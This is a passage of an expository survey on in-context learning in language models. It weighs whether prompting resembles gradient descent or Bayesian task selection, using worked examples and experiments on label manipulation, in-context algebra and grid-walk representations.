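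The order of computation is another reason to doubt the strong version. Fine-tuning updates layer 5 using an error measured at the end of the network and passed back through all the later layers, but in a forward pass, layer 5 can depend only on layers 1 to 4. Deutch and colleagues devised a form of gradient descent that follows the forward order, in which each layer predicts the next token and learns from that prediction alone. Its average score was 0.17, up from 0.10 but still low. The regression experiments mostly avoid this problem because their forward pass trains only a very shallow model, held in the activations. Dai and colleagues claimed that the forward pass fine-tunes the language model itself, so they meant something quite different by "gradient descent" than the regression researchers did.

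Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared behaviour more directly, starting with the effect of example order. Gradient descent that averages the error over all the examples gives the same result in any order, just as $6+24$ equals $24+6$ in the calculation above. But reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer. Using LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion weights, Shen and colleagues put eight news-classification examples in ten different orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. They varied more with prompting than with fine-tuning, even when fine-tuning used versions of gradient descent that take the examples one at a time, where order can matter.

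They also gave the model one, two, four or eight examples from each of four datasets, either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data, and compared the ten tokens to which it then assigned the highest probability. These tokens overlapped more between two prompts with the same examples in a different order than between prompting and fine-tuning. The same was true when they fine-tuned only a small part of the network, chosen to fit the theory.

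Fine-tuning also needed far more data. Its accuracy on the news task was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. On SST2 it was 49% with eight and 75% with 512. Shen and colleagues suggest that a prompt may help a model recognise a task it already knows, which gradient descent on a few examples wouldn't do.

They fine-tuned for 200 passes over at most eight examples, whereas Dai and colleagues used a single pass, so some of the difference they found between prompting and fine-tuning may come from overfitting. They also object that the hand-built layer of von Oswald and colleagues needs key and query matrices that are more than 99.99% zeros, unlike LLaMA's. This is a weaker point, because many different matrices give the same computation. And they couldn't test every part of the network that might serve as the small inner model. But they did show that prompting LLaMA-7B doesn't behave like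 fine-tuning it in any of the ways they tried.

### Context as a change to the weights

In *Learning without training*, a 2025 paper from Google Research, Dherin, Munn and colleagues took up this idea in a different form. They proved that a context has the same effect on a transformer's output as a particular change to its weights. Their result covers softmax attention and any prompt, with or without examples.

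It concerns one attention layer followed by a feed-forward step, whose first operation is to multiply by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the last token when the context is missing, and $a_C$ the output when the context is there. With the context, the feed-forward step starts by computing $Wa_C$. We want a change $\Delta W$ that gives the same result without the context:

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a=W a_C,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta W\,a=W(a_C-a).$$

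The following matrix satisfies this condition:

$$\Delta W=\frac{W(a_C-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

To check it, multiply by $a$. The term $a^{\top}a$ equals $\lVert a\rVert^2$ and cancels the denominator, which leaves $W(a_C-a)$. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank-one because all its rows are multiples of a single row, here $a^{\top}$. Take a case with two numbers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a_C=\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

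The context moves the attention output by $(2,0)$, and $W$ turns this into $(2,0)$. Since $\lVert a\rVert^2=2$, the formula gives

$$\Delta W=\frac12\begin{pmatrix}2\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W+\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The original weights with the context give $Wa_C=(5,1)$, and the changed weights without the context give $(2+3,\,1)=(5,1)$. The rest of the block therefore receives the same input in both cases and produces the same output.

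The proof assumes only that the attention layer can run with or without the context and that $a$ is not zero, since the formula divides by the length of $a$. Real transformers also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the feed-forward step and add it back afterwards. These require a second change, to a list of constants called the bias, and a deep network needs both changes in every layer. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) has since generalised the result.

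The formula gives only one of the possible changes. In the example, adding 2 to the top-left entry of $W$ and leaving the rest alone would also turn the output into $(5,1)$. Dherin and colleagues single out their $\Delta W$ because it is the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of the squared entries.

The first experiment tested the theorem on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression with two-number inputs. The outputs of the original network with the context and the altered network without it agreed to about one part in a million. Since the theorem was already proved, this mainly confirms that the result holds despite rounding errors. A second, more informative experiment fine-tuned a one-layer model on the examples in the prompt, one at a time, and compared the resulting weight changes with those implied by the theorem. The two sets of changes reduced the error in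 similar ways and pointed in similar directions.

A third experiment replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a text one step at a time. With attention, the implied changes shrank as the prompt grew longer, as one would expect from a learner settling on an answer, but with the recurrent network they stayed erratic. All of these experiments used regression, so they don't show whether the implied changes in a language model resemble fine-tuning on text.

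### What the equivalence proves

A computer running the model never calculates $\Delta W$, as Dherin and colleagues acknowledge, and the implied change disappears when the context is removed, so the theorem does not mean that a prompt rewrites the model.

The change also differs from one query to the next. Suppose a second query gives an attention output of $(1,-1)$ without the context in the example above, and $(1,0)$ with it. The correct result is then $W(1,0)=(1,0)$. But the $\Delta W$ from the first query does nothing to this one, because $1\times1+1\times(-1)=0$, and the changed weights give $(-1,-1)$. The second query needs its own matrix:

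$$\Delta W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0.5&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Every new token in a conversation is a new query, so weights that exactly replaced the context would have to change at each token. Fine-tuning instead produces one set of weights for all later queries.

Dherin and colleagues looked for a single weight change that would serve many queries. They computed the exact change for each of up to 100 queries with the same context, then found the fixed matrix that came closest to reproducing them all. The more queries they used, the better the matrix did on 100 new ones. Installing such a matrix would be a real and lasting update to the weights, but it would be an approximation, and they tested it only on a single-layer model doing regression.

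The theorem also doesn't show that the context taught the model anything, because it holds for any weights, including random ones. An untrained transformer also undergoes "implicit weight updates" but learns nothing from its prompt. The result is this general because an added term can be rewritten as a change to the multiplier whenever the input isn't zero. Suppose a calculator computes $3x+5$, where the 5 stands for the context. For $x=4$ it gives 17, the same as multiplying by 4.25 and adding nothing. For $x=1$ it gives 8, the same as multiplying by 8. The added 5 is equivalent to a different multiplier for each $x$, but nobody would say that the calculator had learned.

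Dherin and colleagues go further and describe the implied weights as following gradient descent, one step for each token of the prompt. They admit that this form is easy to obtain. Any sequence of weight changes fits it if we can choose a new error for each step. For example, if a weight moves from 2 to 5, that is a gradient step with learning rate 1 on the error $-3w$, whose slope is $-3$. If it then moves to 1, that is a step on the error $4w$. In training, by contrast, the error measures something fixed in advance, such as how badly the model predicted the next word, so following its slope improves the model.

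Dherin and colleagues answer that the steps are interesting because they measure how much each token adds to the effect of the ones before it. They also show that, for linear attention with suitable weights, the invented errors become the ordinary squared error, which recovers the result of von Oswald and colleagues. That is fair, but then the evidence for learning comes from those special weights and the comparison with fine-tuning, not from the general theorem.

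A simpler reason to say that models learn from prompts is that their predictions can improve with more examples. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained improves in this way, even on inputs that were not among the examples. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) observes that, on the surface, this is no different from an ordinary learning algorithm, which takes a dataset and returns predictions. Least squares does the same without any gradient steps, and it would be odd to deny that statisticians learn from data when they use it. Min's requirement of gradient updates therefore seems too strict as a definition of learning, though it may still be a good guess about where new abilities come from.

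Even an exact match with gradient descent would not show that a model had formed a new concept. The attention layer in the worked example can only fit straight lines through zero, whatever the prompt. Given the examples (1, 1) and (2, 4), which come from squaring, and the same learning rate of 0.4, it computes a weight of $0.2\times(1+8)=1.8$ and predicts 5.4 for the input 3, where the right answer is 9. More examples would improve the line, but the layer could not learn squaring from them.

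A feed-forward step before the attention layer can get around this. If it squares each input, the layer only has to fit a line to the squares, and it can get 9. Von Oswald and colleagues showed the same thing with sine waves. Their transformer closely matched a network that had learned useful features of the inputs in training and then took one gradient step on its final layer alone. Both systems learned their features in training and used the examples only to set how those features were combined. Ordinary gradient descent on all the weights would also have adjusted the earlier layers, which is how the network learned its features.

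## Does a prompt select a known concept or build a new one?

Like the sine-wave transformer, a language model may use a prompt to draw on what it learned in training rather than to learn anything new. When GPT-3 reads a few English words with their French equivalents, the examples may only show it which of its existing abilities to use.

Xie, Liang and colleagues developed this idea into a theory in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They suppose that each document in the training data has a hidden concept that governs what tends to follow what. A short biography, for example, usually goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict such text well, a model has to work out what kind of document it is reading, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was",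 GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability. On this view, it has recognised the name-to-nationality pattern it learned from biographies. A "concept" here is only a statistical pattern in documents, which is less than most philosophers mean by the word.

### What examples can do to a belief

Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.9 that the task is translation into French and 0.1 that it is translation into Spanish. Each example in the prompt is ten times likelier if the task is Spanish. After one example, Bayes' rule gives

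$$P(\text{Spanish})=\frac{0.1\times10}{0.1\times10+0.9\times1}=\frac{1}{1.9}\approx0.53.$$

A second example multiplies the odds by ten again, raising the probability to $10/10.9\approx0.92$, and a third raises it to 0.99. The learner has changed its behaviour completely without gaining a new ability, since it could already translate into Spanish.

Now suppose the examples translate English into Italian, but the learner's hypotheses don't include that task. Italian then has a prior of zero, so no evidence can raise its probability. "Book" and "wine" are "libro" and "vino" in both Italian and Spanish, so these examples make the learner more confident that the task is translation into Spanish. It then translates "cheese" as "queso" instead of "formaggio".

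Xie and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let $\theta^*$ be the concept behind the prompt and $\theta$ any other. After $n$ examples, the weight of $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ is

$$\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r(\theta)},$$

where $r(\theta)$ is the average logarithm of how much likelier $\theta$ makes each example than $\theta^*$ does. For French in the first case, $r=\ln(1/10)\approx-2.3$, so its relative weight falls tenfold with each example. The hard part of the proof is that prompts don't look like training text, because no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues showed that the right concept still wins in the end if each example reveals more about it than these odd joins obscure. They assume throughout that the right concept is one of those behind the training data.

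They also trained small transformers on artificial text generated from five concepts. With 64 examples in the prompt and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, a four-layer model predicted the right token 60% of the time and a 16-layer model 85%. When the prompts came from five other concepts, in-context learning failed in the four-layer model. This fits the theory, but training that only requires a model to tell five patterns apart does little to make it learn anything more general.

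Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, also proved that a model can pick up tasks efficiently from a prompt if its training data were a mixture of hidden tasks. They concluded that the model is mostly identifying the task rather than learning it. The assumption about the training data nearly implies this conclusion, so the proof can't show whether real training data leave a model with only a fixed collection of tasks.

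What a prompt can select therefore depends on the hypothesis space. If the space is a list of tasks, a prompt can only pick from the list, but if it includes something as broad as "some straight-line rule", a prompt could pick out a particular line that never occurred in training. A supporter of selection can describe any success as selection by afterwards adding to the space whatever the model learned, much as Fodor could always say that the learner already had the concept. The theory is testable only if someone specifies the space in advance, as Xie and colleagues did with their five concepts.

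### Wrong labels and meaningless labels

If a prompt only helps a model recognise a familiar task, the answers in the examples may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, including GPT-3. (Sewon Min, the lead author, later said that learning requires gradient updates.) They used 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, but only six of these for the two largest models. Each prompt contained 16 examples, and in one condition they replaced every answer with a random one, so a positive film review might be labelled "negative".

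Random labels lowered scores by 5 percentage points or less for nearly all the models. The average loss was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Other changes often lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences reduced them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups, and replacing labels such as "positive" with random English words reduced them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. So the examples helped mainly by showing what the inputs, the possible answers and the format looked like. Min and colleagues concluded that the models learned in the loose sense of adapting to the prompt, but did not learn new tasks in the stricter sense of picking up which label goes with which input.

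Random labels are a weaker test than they seem, however. Suppose a model gives the ordinary reading of "positive" a probability of 0.99 and the reversed reading 0.01, and each label is nine times likelier under the reading it fits. Of 16 random labels, about eight will fit each reading. If the split is even, the evidence cancels out and the model stays at 0.99, so the labels would barely change the answers of even a learner that relied on them heavily.

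Labels that are always wrong are more informative than random ones. In the same calculation, they favour the reversed reading by about 19 trillion to one, so any learner with that reading among its hypotheses should switch to it. With these labels, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, lost only about 10% of its performance on classification tasks. MetaICL, a smaller model with extra training in learning from examples, kept 92% of the benefit that correct examples had given it. Neither model had switched, which is better evidence than the random-label results that these models relied on what they already knew. However, Min and colleagues report that another team found reversed labels much more harmful, and in Min and colleagues' own most extreme case, even random labels lowered GPT-J's performance by nearly 14 points.

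The tasks were also familiar, so a model could do well by relying on its training. In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) made prior knowledge of the labels useless. They replaced "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, removed any description of the task, and chose the meaning of each symbol anew for every prompt. A model could answer correctly only by using the pairs in the prompt. They compared this setup with ordinary labels and with random ones on 16 classification datasets, using models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families.

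With random labels, scores hardly changed with larger models or longer prompts. The smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million weights, already scored about 10 points above chance with eight examples. With arbitrary symbols, small models mostly did worse than with random labels, but the largest ones improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with symbols as with correct ordinary labels. Progress was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

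Large models therefore do more than recognise a task from its general appearance. But a model that works out that 1 marks the good reviews has learned a new label for a distinction it could already make. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the models may be matching the examples to concepts from pretraining, which would make learning new pairings an advanced form of recognition. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that recognising tasks and learning new pairings compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition went with worse in-context learning. Competition would be unlikely if the two were the same ability, so this is some reason to treat them as separate.

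### Rules that never occurred in training

Researchers can't easily tell what a commercial model's training data contained, so to test new rules they usually train a small model themselves. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues trained transformers on linear rules with eight inputs and varied the number of different rules in the training data. They then tested the models on new rules, with up to 16 slightly noisy examples in each prompt.

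They compared the models with two standard methods. The first keeps a list of the training rules $w^{(1)},\dots,w^{(M)}$ and averages them, with most of the weight on those that fit the prompt best:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}a_i\,w^{(i)},\qquad a_i\propto\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\big(y_j-w^{(i)}\!\cdot x_j\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This is exactly the selection that Bayes' rule prescribes, and no method does better on the training rules. The other method, ridge regression, fits a line to the examples directly and allows any line. With a single input it gives $\hat w=\sum x_jy_j/(\sum x_j^2+\sigma^2)$.

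Suppose the training data contained only $y=x$ and $y=3x$, and the prompt gives (1, 5) and (2, 10), which follow $y=5x$. The squared errors add up to $16+64=80$ for $y=x$ and $4+16=20$ for $y=3x$. With $\sigma^2=0.25$, as in the experiments, the list method puts nearly all its weight on $y=3x$, and more examples of $y=5x$ increase that weight. Ridge regression estimates a slope of $25/5.25\approx4.8$, which gets closer to 5 with more examples.

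With up to about 64 training rules, the transformer behaved like the list method and did badly on new rules. With more, it did much better on new rules than the list method could. The turning point lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Further training on the same rules made the model behave more like the list method below that point and more like ridge regression above it. Larger networks needed more rules to reach the turning point, which makes sense if they can store a longer list.

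The model learned the new rules from its prompt, although they had a prior of zero in the training data. Bayes' rule can't raise a prior of zero, so the prior that limits learning has to be the one over the trained model's own hypothesis space, which can be wider than anything in the data. The model learned a general way of fitting lines, even though the list method would have been more accurate on the training rules.

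Raventós and colleagues overstate the novelty of their test tasks when they call them "fundamentally new". Each task was a linear function of eight inputs, with coefficients drawn from the same normal distribution as those in training. The experiment shows that a model can solve tasks it wasn't trained on, but the new tasks all belonged to a family it had been trained on thousands of times.

### Letters without a fixed meaning

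*In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) went further by making the meaning of every symbol depend on the prompt. Each symbol stands for an element of a group, which is a set whose elements combine in pairs according to a few laws. For example, the hours on a three-hour clock (0, 1 and 2) form a group, in which $1+1=2$ and $2+1=0$. If k stands for 0, m for 1 and t for 2, these become "mm = t" and "tm = k". In the next sequence k may stand for a different element of a different group, so the weights can't store what k means.

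The team trained a four-layer transformer only on such sequences, each with 200 facts written using 16 letters. The groups had three to ten elements and came from clocks and from the symmetries of the triangle, the square and the pentagon. For the main test, the team removed the tested fact and its mirror image ("mt" for "tm") from each sequence, so that the model couldn't copy the answer. They also tried structures that obey fewer laws than groups do.

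| Structure | In training? | What its multiplication table obeys | Accuracy when copying is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and polygon groups | Yes | All the group laws | Near perfect with enough facts |
| Three other groups of eight elements | No | All the group laws | Near perfect |
| Semigroup | No | Regrouping three elements doesn't change the result | Good |
| Quasigroup | No | Each element appears once in every row and column | At most 50% |
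| Magma | No | Nothing in particular | Near zero |

The model's failure on magmas doesn't count against it, because when a table follows no law, the entries shown need not contain any information about a missing one. The model also did poorly on quasigroups overall, but with about 50 facts it reached 100% accuracy on questions where elimination leaves one possible answer. It had learned to eliminate answers on groups and could do the same on a kind of structure it had never seen.

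Todd and colleagues worked out much of how the model does this. In the simplest part, copying, one attention head searches for the same fact earlier in the sequence and raises the probability of its answer. If the fact isn't there, the head uses the mirror image, so "tm = k" raises the probability of k for "mt". This can give the wrong answer in the polygon groups, where order matters. The head will also copy a false answer that someone has planted in the sequence.

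The model also detects the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged. The equation "km = m" shows that k is the identity, so "kt" must equal t. One head raises the probability of both letters in the question, k and t, and in this case the copying head lowers the probability of k.

The model can answer a question like "mm" by elimination. The letters k, m and t have appeared in facts together, so the answer should be one of them. In a group, combining m with two different elements always gives different results. The fact "mk = m" therefore rules out m, and "mt = k" rules out k, which leaves t. On the clock, this is $1+1=2$.

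Interventions on the model's internal values support this account. Todd and colleagues took the copying head's output from a sequence where copying worked and inserted it into a sequence where copying didn't work. This raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. They also found a small part of the final attention layer's output that encodes which letters are candidates. When they moved it from one sequence to another, the answer changed to fit the new set of candidates in 99.8% of cases. The account is incomplete because the model also solves a few problems that none of these methods explains. The model is also weak at chaining facts by regrouping, with 60% accuracy at 50 facts and only 40% at 200.

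### Is binding symbols the same as building a concept?

There are about 519 million ways to name eight elements with 16 letters. The model usually performed best after fewer than ten million training sequences, so it can't have memorised every arrangement. It works out what each letter does from the facts in the prompt. Xie and colleagues had suggested that a model might reach some unseen concepts in roughly this way, by learning general operations such as copying and reordering.

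Supporters of selection can reply that training supplied the ideas of an identity and of elimination, and that the sequence only determines which letter has which role. They are right about those general ideas. Every group in training had an identity, so the model could not have invented the notion while reading about an unseen group. Learning from the prompt is more like finding out who is who in an unfamiliar family than forming the concept of a family.

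Still, the letters acquire a role they didn't have before, which is all that some supporters of conceptual role semantics require for meaning. They resemble Carey's placeholders in this respect. The model's grasp of the identity also passes the first two of the five tests for having a concept. Todd and colleagues could tell from the model's internal values whether a question involved the identity, and pushing those values in the right direction made the model treat other questions as if they did. But the model's only task is completing products, so the experiment can't show whether it could use what it had worked out for anything else.

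The model probably doesn't form a concept of an unseen group as a whole, either. Copying, recognising the identity and eliminating answers each find one product at a time, and none requires the model to represent the group. A mathematician who had the concept of that group could say how many elements it has or whether it contains a smaller group. So a general procedure for binding symbols does build something that was not in the weights, a set of roles for these letters, but that set is a new concept only in the modest sense that "screeg" is one.

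### Right answers without the right rule

The algebra model is small and was trained only on algebra. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) tested whether general-purpose language models arrive at the rule behind a set of examples. It used four open models with 24 to 72 billion weights, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral Small families. All four date from 2024 or January 2025, and none was trained to reason at length.

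Each of their 48 concepts was a rule about objects with seven or eight attributes, each of them low, medium or high. For example, an object might be labelled yes when its pressure is high and its temperature is low or medium, whatever its other attributes are. Some rules required all their conditions to hold, others at least one, and others a minimum number. The prompt gave 100 or 200 labelled examples, and the team checked that only one rule fit them. They asked the model either to label a new object or to state the rule.

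The models labelled new objects correctly 67% to 83% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Applying the rules they stated gave the correct label only 50% to 63% of the time. No model named exactly the right set of attributes, and they typically listed about seven, nearly all of those available. Only one model stated any rules equivalent to the right one, and it did so for only 6% of the rules that required every condition to hold. On objects that a model had labelled correctly, its stated rule gave the wrong answer in 32% to 39% of cases.

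The models applied a rule much better when the team gave it to them, so their main difficulty was finding it. Telling them both which attributes mattered and which values counted usually helped, but asking for a chain of thought did not reliably help. With both hints, they stated at least 97% of the all-conditions rules correctly. When the team added one wrong value for each attribute, the figure fell to between 31% and 97%, even though the examples were enough to identify the wrong values.

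The models may have labeled each new object by comparing it with similar ones in the prompt, which would often give the right answer even without the rule. Liu and colleagues did not examine the models' internal values, so they can't exclude that a model had the rule in a form it couldn't put into words, as people do with many rules of grammar. But the results undermine the usual inference that a model has grasped a concept if it predicts well.

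Fine-tuning changed this. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion weights, to state rules and label objects, using only rules with a minimum number of conditions. On new rules of that kind, it went from stating none correctly to stating 97%, and its labelling accuracy rose from 64% to 98%. It did about as well on the two kinds of rule left out of this training. A version trained only to state rules got 96% of them right, but when it was asked directly for labels, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing.

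## Do representations change during use, and does the model use the changes?

A model that labels objects correctly but can't state the rule may still hold the rule in its internal values. Researchers can check this in open models, whose values they can read and alter. These values change as a model reads, and they can mirror a structure that exists only in the prompt. Showing that the model uses that structure is much harder, and researchers disagree about the best-known example.

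### A grid hidden in a list of words

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 everyday words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. From one word, they moved repeatedly to a random neighbour above, below, left or right, listing each word they landed on. This produced sequences such as "apple bird milk sand sun". They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, only the list and not the grid. To continue the list correctly, the model had to output a neighbour of the last word.

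To see how the model represented each word, Park and colleagues averaged its internal values over the word's recent occurrences. They then used principal component analysis to plot the 16 averages along the two directions in which the averages differed most. Early in the walk, the plot looked nothing like the grid, but with enough text, the words moved into roughly the same arrangement. In a similar experiment with words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, as they were on the ring.

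Park and colleagues connect this to conceptual role semantics, since a word's place in the walk gives it a role it doesn't have in ordinary text. They also mention that brain scans of people who watched similar walks through pictures showed a comparable map forming.

Plots can mislead, so they also measured how close neighbouring words were. Let $h_i$ be the average representation of word $i$, and let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The Dirichlet energy is

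$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2.$$

This measure adds up the squared distances between neighbours, so it falls as neighbours move closer together. It would also fall if all the representations shrank towards a single point, which would not be evidence of grid structure. Park and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with rescaled values and got similar but noisier results.

Park and colleagues scored predictions by adding up the probabilities the model gave to all valid next words. Suppose four words lie on a line in the order apple, car, bird, water. If the model has just read "car" and gives "apple" a probability of 0.5 and "bird" 0.3, it scores 0.8. As the walk grew longer, accuracy rose slowly and then much faster, and larger grids needed more text before the fast rise. The energy reached its lowest point shortly before that rise. They concluded that the model reorganises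 its representations and that this allows it to predict well. The timing fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it, because the energy and the accuracy both depend on how much text the model has read.

The model might instead just remember which words it had seen together. To test this, Park and colleagues calculated how accurate a model would be if it gave a valid answer whenever the current word had already appeared. If $n$ words are equally likely at each of $l$ draws, the probability that a given word has appeared at least once is

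$$p=1-\Big(\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)^{l}.$$

With 50 words and 100 draws, the chance that a given word has appeared at least once is 87%, and the chance that it has appeared at least twice is 60%. Llama's accuracy followed neither curve, so Park and colleagues rejected memorisation. But both calculations assume perfect recall after one or two appearances. A model that copies unreliably at first and improves as pairs repeat wouldn't follow these curves either.

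They hypothesise that the model in effect searches for low-energy representations, much as other researchers had claimed that transformers carry out gradient descent on their prompts. They proved that if the representations minimise the energy without collapsing, the two-direction plot must show the graph. This explains why low energy and a clear picture go together, but not how the model reaches low energy, since any process that pulls neighbours together would have a similar effect.

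Another experiment used words whose existing meanings conflicted with the walk, placing the days of the week on a ring in shuffled order. The two strongest directions of the model's representations still showed the usual calendar order, while the third and fourth showed the shuffled order. Yet with enough text, the model predicted the next day according to the shuffled ring. The most prominent pattern in a model's representations is therefore a poor guide to what determines its answers.

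### Copying and mixing

A simpler mechanism may explain both the good predictions and the grid. In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) argues that the model mostly copies pairs of words it has already seen, and that the grid is a side effect.

The copying needs two kinds of attention head. Suppose the text contains "apple bird" and later reaches "apple" again. When the model first processed "bird", a previous-token head attended to the word before it and added the information that "apple" came just before. At the second "apple", an induction head attends to "bird" because that position carries this information, and raises the probability that "bird" comes next. Together, the heads predict that if B followed A earlier, it will probably follow A again. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" earlier is a neighbour of "apple",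 so copying always gives a valid answer, and a model can do it without representing the grid.

Arditi tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by switching off some of its 1,024 attention heads. With all the heads on, accuracy on the four-by-four grid reached about 0.90 after roughly a thousand words. Guessing based only on which 16 words were in use would give an accuracy of about 0.2.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy | Is the grid still visible? |
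|---|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 | Yes |
| 32 chosen at random from the other heads | About 0.85 | Not reported |
| The 32 strongest induction heads | About 0.40 | Yes |
| The 32 strongest previous-token heads | About 0.30 | No |

Switching off just four induction heads lowered accuracy to about 0.60, and switching off just two previous-token heads brought it below that. Without its main induction heads, the model still had a clear grid in its representations but could no longer predict well (third row of the table), so the grid alone can't account for the good predictions. The grid might still contribute to them. Park and colleagues found in a preliminary test that altering the values along the plotted directions affected accuracy, although those values may also help identify the current word, which copying requires.

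Why would copying produce a grid? A previous-token head mixes each word's representation with that of the word before it, which in a random walk is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's representation therefore includes a little of all its neighbours. Four words on a ring are enough to show the effect. Call them A, B, C and D, and start with representations that have nothing in common:

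$$A=(1,0,0,0),\quad B=(0,1,0,0),\quad C=(0,0,1,0),\quad D=(0,0,0,1)$$

The squared distance between any two is $1^2+1^2=2$, so nothing in these numbers reveals the ring. Now average each word equally with the mean of its two neighbours. The neighbours of A are B and D, whose mean is $(0,0.5,0,0.5)$, so A becomes

$$A'=\tfrac12(1,0,0,0)+\tfrac12(0,0.5,0,0.5)=(0.5,\,0.25,\,0,\,0.25).$$

In the same way, B becomes $(0.25,0.5,0.25,0)$ and C becomes $(0,0.25,0.5,0.25)$. The squared distance between the neighbours A and B is $4\times0.25^2=0.25$, and between the opposites A and C it is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. After one round of averaging, the distances reflect the ring, with neighbours closer together than opposites. Counting each pair once, the energy has fallen from 8 to 1. Much of that fall comes from all four words moving closer together, but the neighbours' share of the total squared distance has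 also fallen, from two thirds to a half.

Arditi did the same with 16 random lists of 4,096 numbers, adding to each the mean of its neighbours on the grid. (Adding instead of averaging doubles every number but doesn't change the shape.) A plot of the results showed a clear four-by-four grid. The model's individual representations also fit this account. When "math" came after "plane", for example, its representation tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

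Arditi acknowledges gaps in this account. Real attention heads transform what they copy instead of simply adding it, and later layers transform it again. Simple mixing also doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many words, since previous-token heads work from the start of the text.

### A grid and a ring in the same text

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, a preprint from May 2026, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues tried to decide between the two explanations by giving Llama-3.1-8B text that mixed two structures. Each stretch of 100 words came from a walk on either a four-by-four grid or a ring of 16 words. When the grid and the ring used the same words and supplied about equal amounts of text, the representations showed both shapes, in directions at right angles to each other. Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have blended the shapes into one, but they don't report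 what neighbour mixing alone would produce from the same text, a comparison their argument needs.

They also found that the model needed more text to learn the grid than the ring, which they interpret as a preference for simpler structures. But the grid has 24 connections and the ring has 16, so each pair of neighbouring words comes up about one and a half times as often in the ring for a text of the same length, and this repetition would also help a model that was only copying. Their measure of energy also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the ring became visible, although it should fall if neighbours are getting closer.

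Their interventions on the model's internal values give better evidence. In one experiment, they ran the model on a grid text and a ring text that ended with the same word. They copied the internal values at the last position from the grid run into the ring run and measured how far the model's predictions shifted from ring neighbours to grid neighbours. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete switch), the effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30. The layer 30 result is weaker evidence than it looks because the model has only 32 layers. By that point, the values at the last position have nearly settled the next word, so copying them amounts to copying the answer.

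From layer 26 on, the copied values also favoured grid neighbours that the ring text had never shown next to the last word. But the values came from a run on 1,400 words of the grid walk, which had probably shown most of those pairs. Induction heads in that run could have supplied the answers, so this result is not strong evidence of a map.

The other intervention used less information. Kowalyshyn and colleagues calculated the average difference between the model's values in grid texts and ring texts, then added this single list of numbers to the values in new ring texts. At the highest strength, this moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards the grid. A random list of the same size moved it 2%, and a list calculated with the labels "grid" and "ring" shuffled had almost no effect. Subtracting the original list moved the preference the other way. The model therefore has some general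 signal about which structure it is reading that influences its answers. Adding the list did much less to promote particular pairs that the text had not shown, as expected if those pairs mostly come from copying.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model both copies pairs and represents something about the overall structure, and that neither explanation is sufficient alone. This is plausible, but their results are evidence of a much weaker kind of structure than a map the model could use.

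A better test of copying is whether a model can predict pairs of words that its text never contained. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this test on Google's Gemma-2-27B in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*. The text followed a walk around a hidden four-by-four grid. Each place on the grid stood for four related words, such as four animals or four foods, and each step of the walk added one of the four at random. The animals might be next to the foods, for example, but the text would never contain "dog" followed by "bread". After a long walk, the model rated withheld pairs like this one higher than pairs from places that weren't neighbours, and the effect was far stronger than near the start of the text.

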